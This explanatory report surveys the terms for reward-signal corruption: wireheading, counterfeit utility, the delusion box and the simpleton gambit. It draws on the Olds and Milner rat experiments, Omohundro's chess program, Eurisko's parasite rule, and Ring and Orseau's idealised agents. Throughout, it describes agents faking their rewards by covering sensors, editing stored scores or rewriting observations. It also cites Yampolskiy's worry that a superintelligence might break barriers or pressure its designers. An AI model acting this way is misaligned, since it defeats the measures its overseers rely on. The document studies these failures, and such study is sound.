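# Wireheading, delusion or counterfeit utility: what to call it when an agent corrupts its own reward signal

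## Rewards, utilities and the origin of the word wireheading

Many artificial agents use a number to choose what to do. A program that learns a video game gets points, and a robot that learns to walk gets a score for the distance it covers. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the agent tries actions, receives the number, and shifts towards the actions that raised it. The number stands in for something the designers want, but sometimes an agent can raise the number without achieving what they want.

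Writers on AI have called this wireheading, self-delusion, counterfeit utility, reward tampering and reward hacking. The names overlap, and people often use the same name for different acts. "Wireheading" alone has been applied to everything from an electrode in a rat's brain to contraception. Each name also implies something about what the agent believes or feels, which may be wrong. This report uses "reward-signal corruption" as the neutral term for every case in which the number guiding the agent diverges from what it stands for.

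### A cleaning robot

Suppose someone who wants a clean room has a robot to clean it. A camera on the ceiling photographs the floor once a minute, and the robot steers by the photographs. A small program counts the patches of dirt in each photograph and writes a score into the robot's memory. The score is zero if the program finds no dirt and minus one for each patch it finds. The robot learns from this score.

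The photograph is an observation, meaning information that reaches the agent through its sensors. The counting program is the reward function, the rule that computes a score from its inputs, and the score is the reward signal. If v is the number of patches visible in the photograph, the reward function is r = −v. The owner cares about d, the number of patches in the room whether or not they appear in the photograph. This makes v a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one the owner cares about. As long as the robot lowers v by removing dirt, d falls too, and there is no practical need to distinguish them.

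Now suppose the room has ten patches of dirt and the robot can do things other than clean. It can push the dirt under a rug. It can cover the camera with a cloth, since the program finds no dirt in a black photograph. If a designer made the program reject black photographs, the robot could hold a picture of a clean floor in front of the lens. It can also leave the dirt and the camera alone and overwrite the number in its memory.

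| What the robot does | Dirt in the room (d) | Photograph | Dirt counted (v) | Stored score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the floor | 0 | Clean floor | 0 | 0 |
| Pushes the dirt under the rug | 10 | Clean floor | 0 | 0 |
| Covers the camera | 10 | Black | 0 | 0 |
| Edits the stored score | 10 | Dirty floor | 10 | Whatever the robot writes |

Each trick leaves the owner equally badly off but breaks the chain from floor to score in a different place. When the dirt is under the rug, the photograph is accurate and the program counts correctly, and the designer's mistake was choosing to count visible dirt. When the cloth is over the lens, the program still counts correctly, but the photograph no longer shows the floor. When the robot edits its memory, the photograph and the count are both right, but the score no longer depends on either.

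Editing the score also has no natural ceiling. Using the rug or the cloth raises the score to zero at best, the same as honest cleaning, while a robot with access to its memory can write in a million. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) describes the extreme version, in which a machine converts the matter of the universe into memory to store an ever larger number. A robot could also rewrite the counting program to return a high score for every photograph. This is still an edit to the machinery of scoring, but the robot doesn't have to overwrite the number again a minute later.

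Whether the robot has any reason to do these things depends on its utility function, the rule by which an agent ranks outcomes, or whole histories of events, when it chooses its actions. The usual formula has the agent pick the action with the highest expected utility:

a* = argmax_a E[U(h) | a]

Here h is a history that might follow action a, U(h) is its utility, and E is the average over possible histories, weighted by their probabilities. The formula does not require U to be related to the score.

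Suppose the robot understands how its camera, counting program and memory work, and each trick takes less effort than cleaning. If U is the sum of the stored scores, the rug, the cloth and the edit all increase U, and the edit increases it most. If U is minus the number of dirt patches in the photographs, the rug and the cloth still increase it, but editing the memory does not, because U does not depend on the stored score. If U is minus d, as estimated from everything the robot knows about the room, none of the tricks increases U, so long as the robot remembers what is under the rug. The hardware and the score are the same in all three cases, so an observer who knows only that the robot receives a reward signal cannot predict which tricks it will use.

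The literature does not always distinguish utility from reward. Yampolskiy, for instance, treats "utility function" as another name for "reward function". This is harmless when the agent's utility is the sum of its rewards, but it causes confusion over whether an agent could receive a reward signal and rank outcomes by something else. Several of the arguments over naming depend on that question.

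### Olds and Milner's rats

The "wire" in wireheading was an electrode. According to an account by James Olds in HedWeb's *James Olds*, he and Peter Milner, working at McGill University in Montreal in the early 1950s, originally planned to explore the reticular system of the midbrain, which helps control sleep. A group at Yale had just found a brain region where stimulation made animals avoid whatever had triggered it, and Olds and his colleagues wanted to know whether animals might seek stimulation in a different region.

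The discovery was an accident. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), a biographical memoir, Olds had put a rat in an open field and was giving it quarter-second bursts of current with a hand-held button. He noticed that the rat kept going back to where it had received the last shock. He then repeated the shocks only there, and the rat kept returning. He demonstrated the effect to the laboratory the following Monday.

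A rat's return to a corner is suggestive but a loose measure, so Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, ran the formal test in a Skinner box, a chamber with a lever for the animal to press. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the procedure, which ran over two consecutive days. During a three-hour "acquisition" period, each press of the lever sent current into the electrode in the rat's brain. During a 30-minute "extinction" period, the lever did nothing. The experimenters divided the time into 30-second intervals and scored each rat by the share of intervals in which it pressed at least once.

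The experimenters compared each rat's scores with the current on and off. Some rats press levers often for no reason, so a high rate alone would prove little. If a rat pressed more with the current on, they took stimulation at that site to be rewarding. If it pressed less, they took it to be punishing, and if the current made no difference, neutral. They found sites of all three kinds.

The effect was large in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus. According to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, rats with septal electrodes pressed the lever at least once in more than 75% of half-minute periods while it delivered current, and in fewer than 22% once the current was off. Coggle counts only 15 rats in the experiment, seven of which showed a rewarding effect. Both sources are study aids, so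 their exact figures are less reliable than the description of the design, which NeuWrite West documents with quotations from the paper. Olds and Milner suggested that no reward in earlier animal experiments had controlled behaviour so strongly.

Two details have changed in the retelling, the first being where the electrodes went. Popular accounts often put them in the nucleus accumbens, but the 1954 paper has the septal area in its title. NeuWrite West credits the result for the nucleus accumbens, which is close by, to an article that Olds published in 1956. Neuroscientists have since identified the nucleus accumbens as one of the main places where the brain releases dopamine and tied it to the effects of drugs such as cocaine, so writers who half remember the experiment tend to place it there.

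The other claim is that the rats starved. Yampolskiy writes that self-stimulation drove out all interest in sex, sleep, food and water and led to an early death. AISafety.info, an introductory website, says that some of the rats kept pressing the lever until they died of hunger or thirst. This claim cannot come from the 1954 experiment, because three hours is too short for a rat to starve. According to Coggle, the experimenters killed the rats after testing to see where in the brain each electrode had ended up.

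Olds's later work comes closer to the starvation story. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook caption that cites his 1956 article, reports that some of his rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour. A rat pressing that often would eat little, but a day without food does not kill a rat. An experiment showing death by starvation would need rats to choose stimulation over food for much longer. Such an experiment may well be the source of the story, but neither Yampolskiy nor AISafety.info names one.

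The current bypasses the rat's eyes, tongue and stomach, so the rat gets its reward without anything in the cage looking or tasting better. This is most like the cleaning robot's trick of editing its stored score. The comparison is imperfect because the experimenters did the wiring. The rat learned to press a lever, as rats in Skinner boxes ordinarily do, and didn't know that this lever was unusual. The worry in AI is usually about an agent that finds or builds such a connection itself.

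The rat's pressing does not by itself show that it felt pleasure. In 1954 Olds and Milner wrote of "positive reinforcement" and called stimulation rewarding in the sense that an animal will go on giving it to itself if permitted, which is a claim about behaviour. The title of the 1956 article, "Pleasure centers in the brain", makes a claim about experience. Neuroscientists have since separated wanting from liking, because an animal can work hard for something it does not enjoy. The Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing on AI safety, notes in its entry on wireheading that there is some evidence for this distinction. On this view, most proposed forms of wireheading might drive a person to continue without making the person happy, although, according to the same entry, there is no reason why some other form could not produce real pleasure. Yampolskiy warns against equating a program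 that triggers its own reward with a human pleasure seeker, since he knows of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain.

### From current addicts to AI

The word "wireheading" came from science fiction. Larry Niven's novella "The Organleggers" appeared in *Galaxy* in January 1969 and was later reprinted as "Death by Ecstasy". SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) recounts the plot. In 2123, a detective named Gil Hamilton finds his old friend Owen Jennison dead in an armchair. Jennison has starved to death with a grin on his face and a device in his skull that fed current to his brain's pleasure centres. People in Niven's world who get the device know they will become addicted, and the rest of society thinks they asked for it. Hamilton does not believe his friend would have chosen this, and suspects murder.

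There is little evidence that this story introduced the word "wirehead", though many people credit it with both the word and the idea, which was in print by 1969. The extract on AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy* page runs up to the moment when Hamilton describes the device, and there Niven uses the term "current addict". The device is called a "droud". A contributor to the forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* found "wirehead" in "The Defenseless Dead", another Gil Hamilton story, which dates from 1973. This is evidence that the word was in print by then, but Niven may have used it earlier.

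In writing about AI, "wireheading" still evokes a wire that skips the normal route to reward. AISafety.info describes an imaginary counter in the agent's head that determines how satisfied the agent is. The agent is wireheaded if something reaches in and turns the counter up directly while its goals in the world remain unmet. A robot that edits its stored score fits this description very well. The rug example fits badly, because a robot that moves dirt around a room has not reached into anything. Whether the cloth over the camera fits depends on whether one thinks of the camera as part of the counter.

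Yampolskiy similarly defines wireheading as triggering the reward system directly instead of acting on the environment, which again seems to exclude the robot with the rug. But in the same paper he broadens the definition to include students who copy their assignments, companies that pay for favourable reviews, and couples who use birth control. He also counts tricks played on the senses as "indirect" wireheading. In his human examples, someone goes straight for the reward and skips the productive work it was supposed to encourage. By that test, the robot with the rug is wireheading as much as the robot with the edited memory, and the definition no longer requires triggering the reward system directly.

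In 2012, contributors to LessWrong, a web forum for people interested in rationality and AI, argued at length over the rival names. A contributor who wrote as Anja started the argument. She had found no consistent definition of wireheading, so she proposed one based on the gap between an agent's true utility and the substitute it calculates. Her examples included electrodes in rats and the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Tim Tyler preferred "utility counterfeiting" for the whole category and wanted to keep "wireheading" for one type within it. Dozens of comments followed, and many failed to address one another's points because the participants were answering different questions.

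Some argued about which acts the word covers. One participant pointed out that, on a loose enough reading, anyone who drinks diet soda or eats junk food is a wirehead. People can reasonably want a word that broad, but using it won't distinguish a robot that hides dirt from one that edits its memory, and the two problems need different fixes.

Others argued about what the word implies about the agent's mind. Tyler rejected "delusion" because a delusion is a belief held against the evidence, and an agent can corrupt its reward signal without holding any false belief. The robot that covers its camera, for example, may still have an accurate record of where the dirt is. David Pearce, a philosopher who has long argued for engineering more happiness into human life, objected to "counterfeit" on similar grounds. He said that pain is real even when it warns of no injury, so bliss that signals no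 achievement should be considered just as authentic.

The remaining disagreement was over whose standard the agent has failed to meet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the forum's founder, distinguished between people and machines here. A human wirehead satisfies some of their desires at the expense of others, and so can have grounds for regret. An AI that maximises its own reward register is doing exactly what its program defines, and is a failure only relative to its programmers' intentions. Birth control raises the same difficulty in a human case, since it defeats a "purpose" of natural selection that the couple may not share. If the cleaning robot's utility is the sum of its stored scores, then writing a million into memory is a success by the robot's own ranking, and only the owner has a complaint about the ten patches of dirt.

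## A chess program that edits its own win counter: counterfeit utility

The cleaning robot has a reason to edit its memory only if its utility function refers to the stored score. Steve Omohundro made the same point with a chess program in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He called a high utility reading "counterfeit utility" when it does not match the outcome it is meant to measure. He also predicted that almost every sufficiently capable goal-driven system would protect its utility measurements from corruption.

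### The win counter

The program's utility is the total number of games it wins over its future. It chooses actions using a model of the world that includes the program itself. A counter in its memory goes up by one after each win. Because the program can write to its own memory, it could raise the counter without playing.

Omohundro argued that a chess program would not edit its own win counter. Before changing itself, the program uses its model to predict what the changed version would do. A version that increments its own counter wins no extra games, and it wins fewer if it spends its time incrementing instead of playing. The program compares the two futures by games won, so it does not make the change.

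Suppose the program has time for 100 more games and expects to win 60 of them.

| What the program does | Games won | Rise in the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Plays 100 games | 60 | 60 |
| Plays 100 games and adds one false win | 60 | 61 |
| Increments the counter instead of playing | 0 | 1,000,000 |

A program that maximises games won rejects the last option, which yields 0 wins instead of 60. It is indifferent between the first two, provided the false win takes no time to add. Omohundro went further and wrote that the system would work hard to prevent wirehead behaviour, but it is not obvious why one false win that takes no time to add should call for hard work. Past wins are the same whatever the program does next, so an error in counting them cancels out when it compares actions. The error would matter if the program used the counter to learn which openings work, because it might then play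 worse chess. It would also matter if the program's utility stopped rising after a thousand wins, because it might then stop one game too soon.

Omohundro gave the other half of the argument in a talk in March 2008 (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro 2009). He explained that if the utility function is to make the register of wins as big as possible, a sub-program can skip the chess and increment the register. He compared this to the rat hitting its lever or an alcoholic taking a drink. The register-maximising program chooses the option in the last row of the table.

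The program that values games won will refuse only if its model also represents "games of chess" and "winning" correctly. If the model represents a win as an increase in the counter, the program will predict a million wins from the last option and choose it. Tyler, in *The Wirehead Problem*, listed two requirements for an agent that resists wireheading: it must judge changes to its goals by its current goals, and those goals must accurately represent what it is supposed to produce. He thought the main problems came from the second requirement. His example is a machine that finds prime numbers and counts them. If its utility function refers to the count, the machine can write numbers into the counter without testing anything.

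Judging changes by current goals does not rule out every change. In the talk, Omohundro described three odd cases in which an agent would alter its own utility function:

- An agent that values the length of time for which its stored utility function reads zero does best by overwriting that function.
- An agent short of storage might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use.
- An agent in a conflict might add a taste for costly revenge and show its code to its enemies, so that they hesitate to attack.

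These changes all score well under the agent's original utility function, so an edited utility function is not in itself evidence of counterfeiting. Ordinarily, though, an agent resists changes to its utility function. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagined someone trying to make the chess robot value checkers as well. The robot resists because it would then play less chess.

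### The Eurisko rule that took credit for other rules' work

Something close to counterfeiting had already succeeded in a real program, Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many different fields. Eurisko guided its search with heuristics, or rules of thumb, which it could change. It rated each rule by how often that rule had contributed to a good result.

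One rule did nothing except look for highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. According to Omohundro, whom Yampolskiy quotes, this "parasite" got a very high rating because it seemed partly responsible for anything good that happened in the system.

The chess program judges a change in advance, by predicting how many games will follow from it. Eurisko judged a rule afterwards, by looking up a record that the rule could write to. A better measure of a rule's contribution would be

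contribution = (discoveries with the rule) − (discoveries without it)

By this measure the parasite scores zero or less, since it used computing time and proposed nothing. Eurisko evidently made no such comparison. Brian Tomasik (2014) suggested that some agents may avoid faking their rewards because they are too simple to know how, and others because they are clever enough to see that it would defeat their current goals. Neither reason applied to Eurisko, because its rules could alter the record and it had no model that would have shown the alteration to be worthless.

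It is also hard to say whether the rule or Eurisko did the counterfeiting. The rule had no goals and predicted nothing. Eurisko as a whole had a purpose, but it gained nothing from the false credit, which in effect harmed it. The rule falsified the list Eurisko used to calculate the rule's rating rather than overwriting the rating, so the calculation was correct, as it is when the cleaning robot covers its camera.

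Another of Eurisko's failures fits Omohundro's argument better. Lenat would leave the program running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it could then meet its goal by doing nothing for the rest of the night. A program that judged the change by its existing goals would have predicted a night without discoveries and rejected the change.

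### Yampolskiy's doubts about the planner

Lenat responded by separating the code that judged Eurisko's work from the code that Eurisko could modify. Yampolskiy thinks this is likely to work for early systems but to backfire with a superintelligent one, which might break the barrier, get a third party to break it, or pressure its designers. Omohundro similarly said that an intelligent machine will treat a barrier as a problem to solve if changing itself would serve its goals.

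Yampolskiy's survey covers other fixes and finds a weakness in most of them. Designers could let the agent edit its reward function and restore the original after a short time, but the agent could then make one temporary edit after another. They could give the agent a revulsion against modifying itself, but Tyler pointed out that it might then hire someone else to modify it. Competition could weed out machines that wirehead, because they would stop improving, but a single dominant superintelligence would have no competitors.

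Yampolskiy describes the consensus among researchers at the time as being that a sufficiently capable agent will protect its own goals. He quotes Yudkowsky's illustration, in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he does not want people killed and can predict what the pill would do. By the same reasoning, the chess program would not edit its win counter.

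Yampolskiy objects that a real agent which finds a pill does not know what it does. Suppose an agent judges the consequences of changing itself correctly 99% of the time. Its chance of making n such judgements without a mistake is

0.99ⁿ

if the mistakes are independent. This is about 37% for a hundred judgements and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand. Yampolskiy concludes that a machine making trillions of decisions a second would go astray as soon as someone switched it on.

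The conclusion is too strong, because very few of those decisions would concern self-modification, and a mistaken modification might only make the agent slower. The agent could also check important changes more than once. But the problem remains even if the agent makes decisions much more slowly. A program that considered one change a day at this error rate would probably make a mistake within three months, and if the mistake damaged its utility function, the program would judge all later changes by the damaged version. Omohundro's argument explains why such a program would not corrupt its utility function on purpose, but the program could still do so by accident.

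Yampolskiy's other, weaker objection is that an agent which fully understood its own design might realise that its "meta-goal" is to fulfil goals in general, and so switch to easier ones. But the chess program's utility is the number of games it wins, so fulfilling some other goal adds nothing unless its designers also gave it utility for fulfilling goals of any kind.

Real systems may also not resemble Omohundro's planner at all. *AI prediction case study 5* gives people as a possible counterexample, because they are not expected-utility maximisers and many make no attempt to become more rational. An agent like that might edit its counter on an impulse that its own considered ranking would reject.

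### Tyler's two kinds of counterfeit

Tyler wanted a vocabulary that covered both the chess counter and the delusion box. His 2011 essay "Utility counterfeiting", which he summarised in the 2012 discussion on LessWrong, divides the category into the "wirehead problem", in which the agent gets utility directly, and the "pornography problem", in which it gets utility by manipulating its sensory inputs. Yampolskiy explains the second name by pointing out that pornography gives the viewer stimuli that evolution tied to sex, and so to having children, when no children can result.

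Under this scheme, editing the win counter is wireheading, and putting a cloth over the cleaning robot's camera is pornography. Hiding dirt under the rug is harder to classify because the robot has changed neither its memory nor its sensors. It has changed what the camera sees, which could count as manipulating its sensory input, but cleaning the floor does that too. Either Tyler needs another category or hiding the dirt is not counterfeiting.

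Tyler did not always distinguish between his two problems. In *The Wirehead Problem* he described a superintelligence with the goal of cooling the planet. Its designers tell it to minimise the readings on a set of thermometers, which it can do by putting the thermometers in liquid nitrogen. Under his own classification this is the pornography problem, but the essay presents it as an example of the wirehead problem, alongside the counter of primes.

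Another contributor, Joshua Fox, proposed sorting the cases by what the agent maximises. An agent that maximises the value in a register can overwrite it, and Fox thought something similar had happened in Eurisko. An agent that maximises a function of its inputs can hijack the inputs or any later stage of the calculation, and one that maximises a reward from outside can hijack the channel that delivers it. Fox's scheme has an advantage over Tyler's because it connects each kind of tampering to an agent with a reason to do it.

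In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Bill Hibbard defended the wider use of "wireheading". He argued that a reinforcement learner using a delusion box is precisely analogous to the rat pressing its lever, because its action increases the reward it observes. He accepted that the analogy cannot be as precise for agents without reward signals. Tyler's two problems are the same for a learner whose reward is part of its observations, because rewriting the observations also rewrites the reward.

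### The simpleton gambit

Tyler replied to Hibbard's usage by proposing an even narrower one, which would reserve "wireheading" for the "simpleton gambit". Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had introduced this thought experiment in a 2011 paper on agents that can modify their own code. The environment offers the agent the greatest possible reward from then on if it replaces its code with that of a simpleton, a program that always takes the same action, whatever it observes.

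Whether an agent will change its own code depends on what it values. Yampolskiy summarises Orseau and Ring's results as showing that agents that seek a goal or knowledge will do so under pressure from the environment if this maximises their utility, while an agent that values only the survival of its original code will not.

In the gambit, the environment really does give the agent the reward, as the agent correctly predicted, so nothing is forged. The gambit still resembles wireheading in some respects, because the agent interferes with its own workings and ends up stupid and very well rewarded, much like the popular image of a wirehead.

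Omohundro's chess program illustrates the difference between the simpleton gambit and counterfeit utility. Suppose a federation of chess players offers to resign every game against the program forever if it deletes everything it knows about chess and always opens by moving the same pawn. If the program believes the offer and a resignation counts as a win, it should take this simpleton gambit, because it will win more games than it could by playing well. It would still refuse the counterfeit utility of incrementing its win counter, because that wins no games. Both decisions follow from the same utility function.

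Tyler made wireheading a kind of utility counterfeiting, but then proposed to keep the word for a case in which the utility can be genuine. "Self-lobotomy for reward" would describe that case better and leave "wireheading" for the edited counter, which seems to fit Tyler's original definition of getting utility directly.

### Forged money, oil vouchers and hyperinflation

Calling a false utility reading "counterfeit" compares it to forged money. Yampolskiy explains that money is supposed to measure the value of goods and services, but a forger produces the money without producing the goods or services. Tyler used the same example and added forged products, reputations and qualifications.

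The comparison fits because banknotes and win counters both normally record that a person or program has done something useful. But a forger can get bread from a shopkeeper who mistakes a forged note for a real one, while nobody gives the chess program anything in exchange for a false win. The Eurisko parasite is much more like a forger, because the system accepted its false credit and gave it real standing among the rules.

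Tyler also rightly listed bank robbery as a way of going straight for the reward. A bank robber takes genuine banknotes, so "going straight for the reward" is a wider idea than counterfeiting. An agent could also do it by seizing real rewards from their rightful source.

Forgery also requires someone who can tell a real note from a false one, and an AI can only use its own standard. This came up in a 2008 online exchange about an AI with a utility function based on market prices. In the example, an "oil bank" issues vouchers, each exchangeable for a barrel of oil. One participant objected that the vouchers would be worthless and that everyone, including the AI, would realise it. Another replied that the bank would exchange any particular voucher, so each one could keep its market price. People value the gold in Fort Knox similarly, by multiplying the price of an ounce by the number of ounces,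 although selling it all at once would make the price collapse.

Suppose the bank holds 1,000 barrels at $100 each and issues a million vouchers. The oil is worth $100,000, but a utility function that multiplies the price of a voucher by the number of vouchers returns $100 million. The AI can get this result without editing a counter, so the second participant said it was not wireheading. The objector then cited Omohundro's claim that AIs will try to prevent counterfeit utility. The reply was that an AI will do so "assessing that via its current utility function", which doesn't help if the designers wrote the wrong function.

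This reply limits what follows from Omohundro's argument. The chess program guards against false wins because it values wins. An AI that values vouchers at their market price will guard against forged vouchers, perhaps very effectively, even while the bank issues far more genuine ones than it has oil to redeem. The owner would consider these genuine vouchers counterfeit, but the AI has no reason to treat them that way.

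Tyler had a similar dispute about hyperinflation in another thread. He argued that money represents utility and that hyperinflation is its equivalent of wireheading. An opponent replied that this is a way in which money and utility differ. Wireheading, he said, produces a lot of something else, such as happiness, but little utility under most plausible utility functions, and it would be absurd to claim that a government can print as much utility as it likes. Tyler answered that hyperinflation is a form of utility counterfeiting, which belongs on the wirehead side of his scheme, and that it turns out badly for countries, just as wireheading does for those who choose it.

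The two sides were using "utility" for different things. If M is the amount of money and P is the price level, the money can buy M/P worth of goods. When M and P both rise a thousandfold, there are far more banknotes, but they buy no more bread than before. Tyler is right that the number no longer tracks what it is supposed to measure, and his opponent is right that printing money doesn't create bread. But a government that prints too much money isn't counterfeiting, because every note is legal tender. Each note buys less as prices rise, whereas a win counter has no price that adjusts in this way.

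Tyler also said in this exchange that "there is no utility apart from representations". This undermines his own term, because a counterfeit has to misrepresent something. If the counter's reading doesn't represent anything beyond itself, a counter that the program edited to a million is as good as one that reached a million through chess. Omohundro's argument avoids this problem because the program's utility refers to games, and the counter only records them.

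### Counterfeit by whose standard?

It is much harder to say what the reading is supposed to measure in people. The LessWrong contributor Ghatanathoah argued that pornography is not an example of counterfeit utility, because the viewer's utility is real. People want pleasurable sexual experiences, and pornography provides one, though it is less satisfying than sex. The utility is counterfeit only for natural selection, imagined as an agent that wants people to reproduce. On this view, Tyler had confused a creature's goals with those of whatever created it.

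Tyler denied that he was taking nature's side. He thought pornography was a reasonable example even by people's stated goals, because it imitates finding a mate, which people want, without bringing it any closer. Ghatanathoah replied that people want a mate but also enjoy looking at naked bodies for its own sake. He added that most will drop pornography at once for a chance of real sex, which suggests that they were making do with second best. Tyler answered that one could excuse practically any example this way. One could say that people who watch *Friends* might be learning about social interaction rather than feeding themselves a fake social life, and that someone with a cute dog might want to love and be loved rather than have a substitute baby. He added that the problem he saw with pornography did not require anyone to prefer the fake when the real thing was available.

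Ghatanathoah has the better of this argument. The viewer's ranking may be

U(sex with a partner) > U(pornography) > U(neither)

and there is nothing false about the middle term. Someone who eats bread because there is no cake has not counterfeited cake. To show that the utility is counterfeit, Tyler would need evidence that the viewer's brain registers more than the experience is worth to the viewer, for instance that it responds as if a mate were present and the viewer stops looking for one. That may be true of some people, but the fact that they watch pornography does not establish it.

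Part of the difficulty is that happiness can be either what a person ultimately values or a proxy for something else. If it is what they ultimately value, they are open to wireheading, according to the LessWrong post *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*. If it is only a proxy, most entertainment and non-reproductive sex yield what the post calls "counterfeit utilons" (a utilon is an imaginary unit of utility). Few people would accept that most of what they do for fun yields only counterfeit utility.

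David Pearce asked for a duller, less loaded term, because "counterfeit" prejudges the value of bliss. He also pointed out that the label would apply to much else. Evolution made wealth, power and status seem valuable in themselves because pursuing them tended to spread people's genes. If utility is counterfeit whenever it arose to serve some other purpose, then so is most of what people care about, including much of the pleasure they take in their friends.

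A counterfeit note is worthless to anyone who knows what it is, and readers will tend to carry that judgement over to bliss if it is called counterfeit utility. This is a problem even though a defender of the word could fairly say, in principle, that it describes a measurement and leaves open whether the experience is worth having. Calling bliss genuine utility doesn't settle the matter either. *Are wireheads happy?* notes that, in the sense economists use, whatever a person chooses has the higher utility. Utility in this sense tracks wanting, not liking, so someone who keeps pressing the button without enjoying it would be getting genuine utility and no bliss.

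The chess program's counter records games won, so a reading of 61 after 60 wins is false, whatever one thinks about pleasure.

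## An agent that can rewrite its own observations: the delusion box

The chess program refuses false wins because its utility refers to games of chess. Many agents have utility functions that refer only to their own inputs, such as the rewards they receive or the pictures their cameras send. Such an agent may do better by changing its inputs than by changing the world. In 2011, alongside the paper that contains the simpleton gambit, Ring and Orseau published *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, which considers what four such agents would do if they had complete control over what they observed.

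### The inner environment and the box

Ring and Orseau modelled their idealised agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those generated by shorter programs. No real computer could run AIXI, but Ring and Orseau accepted this because they wanted to know what an agent would do if it always found the best strategy.

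At each step t, the agent sends out an action a_t and receives an observation o_t. In the usual set-up, the observation comes straight from the environment. Ring and Orseau divided the environment into an inner environment, which is the world the designers care about, and a "delusion box", which sits between that world and the agent. The action also has two parts:

a_t = ⟨d_t, aᵉ_t⟩

Here aᵉ_t is an ordinary action, such as turning a wheel, and d_t is a program that the agent writes for the box. The inner environment responds to the ordinary action with an observation oᵉ_t. The box runs the agent's program on this observation, and the agent receives the result:

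o_t = d(a_t, oᵉ_t)

At first the box passes every observation through unchanged. Later the agent can program it to return a picture of a clean floor every time, or to return the real observation with one number changed. The inner environment has no access to the program, so nothing in the world reacts to it.

For the cleaning robot, the inner environment is the room with its camera, and the box is anything the robot can put between the camera's output and itself. Ring and Orseau meant the box to stand for any short circuit that a capable agent might find nearby, including reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. They also mention a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and learns to drive in circles. That robot doesn't need a box, because its sensors are accurate and driving in circles does earn the reward.

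The agent does not know at the start that there is a box. It has a probability for this, P(DB), and it chooses the action with the highest expected value:

v(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

In this formula, h is the history so far, ρ(o | ha) is the probability of observing o if the agent takes action a after h, and v(hao) is the value of the resulting history. The value of a history is its utility, weighted by how far in the future it occurs, plus the value of the best action available from there.

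Ring and Orseau make the substantial assumption that the agent has explored enough for P(DB) to be as high as their arguments need. They argue later in the paper, with a technique Orseau had already applied to AIXI, that an agent which values only its own survival will stop exploring in some environments. An agent that stopped exploring too soon might never discover the box.

### Four agents and their reasons

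The four agents differ in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future:

- The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward r_t, between 0 and 1, as part of each observation: o_t = ⟨õ_t, r_t⟩, where õ_t is everything else it observes. Its utility at each step is the latest reward, u(h) = r_|h|, and it counts the rewards up to a fixed horizon.
- The goal-seeking agent has a test that it applies to its observations, u(h) = g(o₁, …, o_|h|). Its utility is 1 at the step when the observations pass the test and 0 at every other step. It can pass only once, and each step of delay halves the value of passing.
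- The prediction-seeking agent has a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, and 0 otherwise.
- The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility function u(h) = −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all the environments that fit what it has observed. It tries to rule out as many as it can by a fixed number of steps ahead.

Suppose the reinforcement learner programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. It gets 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it does not, so it can expect at least P(DB) per step. If it leaves the box alone, let r̄ be the reward it expects in a world that has a box. In a world without one, Ring and Orseau generously allow it the maximum reward of 1. This gives

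v(box) ≥ P(DB)

v(no box) ≤ P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) = 1 − P(DB)(1 − r̄)

The agent must prefer the box once the lower bound on using it exceeds the upper bound on leaving it alone:

P(DB) > 1 − P(DB)(1 − r̄)

P(DB)(2 − r̄) > 1

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄)

| Expected reward without the box (r̄) | Ring and Orseau's threshold for P(DB) | Threshold if the agent expects r̄ in every world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
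| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Ring and Orseau's threshold is the latest point at which the agent switches to the delusion box. The last column drops their generous allowance and assumes that honest work earns r̄ whether or not the box exists. The agent then switches sooner, once P(DB) exceeds r̄. On this assumption, an agent that earns nothing from honest work will try the box if there is any chance it exists. An agent that earns 0.9 switches only when the probability is about 90%, under either calculation. A higher reward for honest work therefore delays use of the box, but does not prevent it if exploration can bring P(DB) arbitrarily close to 1.

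The goal-seeker can need much less convincing. Suppose its test is to see five pictures of a clean floor in a row, and that the robot needs five steps to clean the floor before the five clean pictures can arrive. The honest plan takes 10 steps, but the shortest string of observations that passes the test has only 5 symbols. With the box, the agent can send itself that string immediately:

v(box) ≥ P(DB) · 2⁻⁵ = P(DB)/32

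v(no box) ≤ 2⁻¹⁰ = 1/1024

The agent uses the box once P(DB) exceeds 2⁵⁻¹⁰ = 1/32, or about 3%. The threshold is low because each step saved doubles the value of passing the test. If the honest plan took 20 steps, the threshold would fall to 2⁻¹⁵, or 1 in 32,768, so the agent is more inclined to fake goals that take more work. If the floor were already clean, both routes would take five steps and the agent would have no reason to use the box.

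For the other two agents, suppose there are eight equally likely environments, four of which contain a box. A good predictor makes about −log₂ p errors before it settles on a hypothesis with prior probability p, because each error rules out at least half of the remaining weight. It therefore makes about one error before concluding that there is a box (p = 1/2), and about three before identifying the true environment (p = 1/8). Once the prediction-seeker believes in the box, it can program the box to show it only zeros, and predict zeros. It will make no more errors and will never learn which of the four environments it is in.

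The row of zeros is useless to the knowledge-seeker, which values being surprised. While it uses the box, it can rule out only the four environments without one, so ρ(h) stays at 0.5 and its utility at −0.5. By observing the inner environment, it can rule out all but one, which raises its utility to −0.125 and gives it a good reason to look at the real world.

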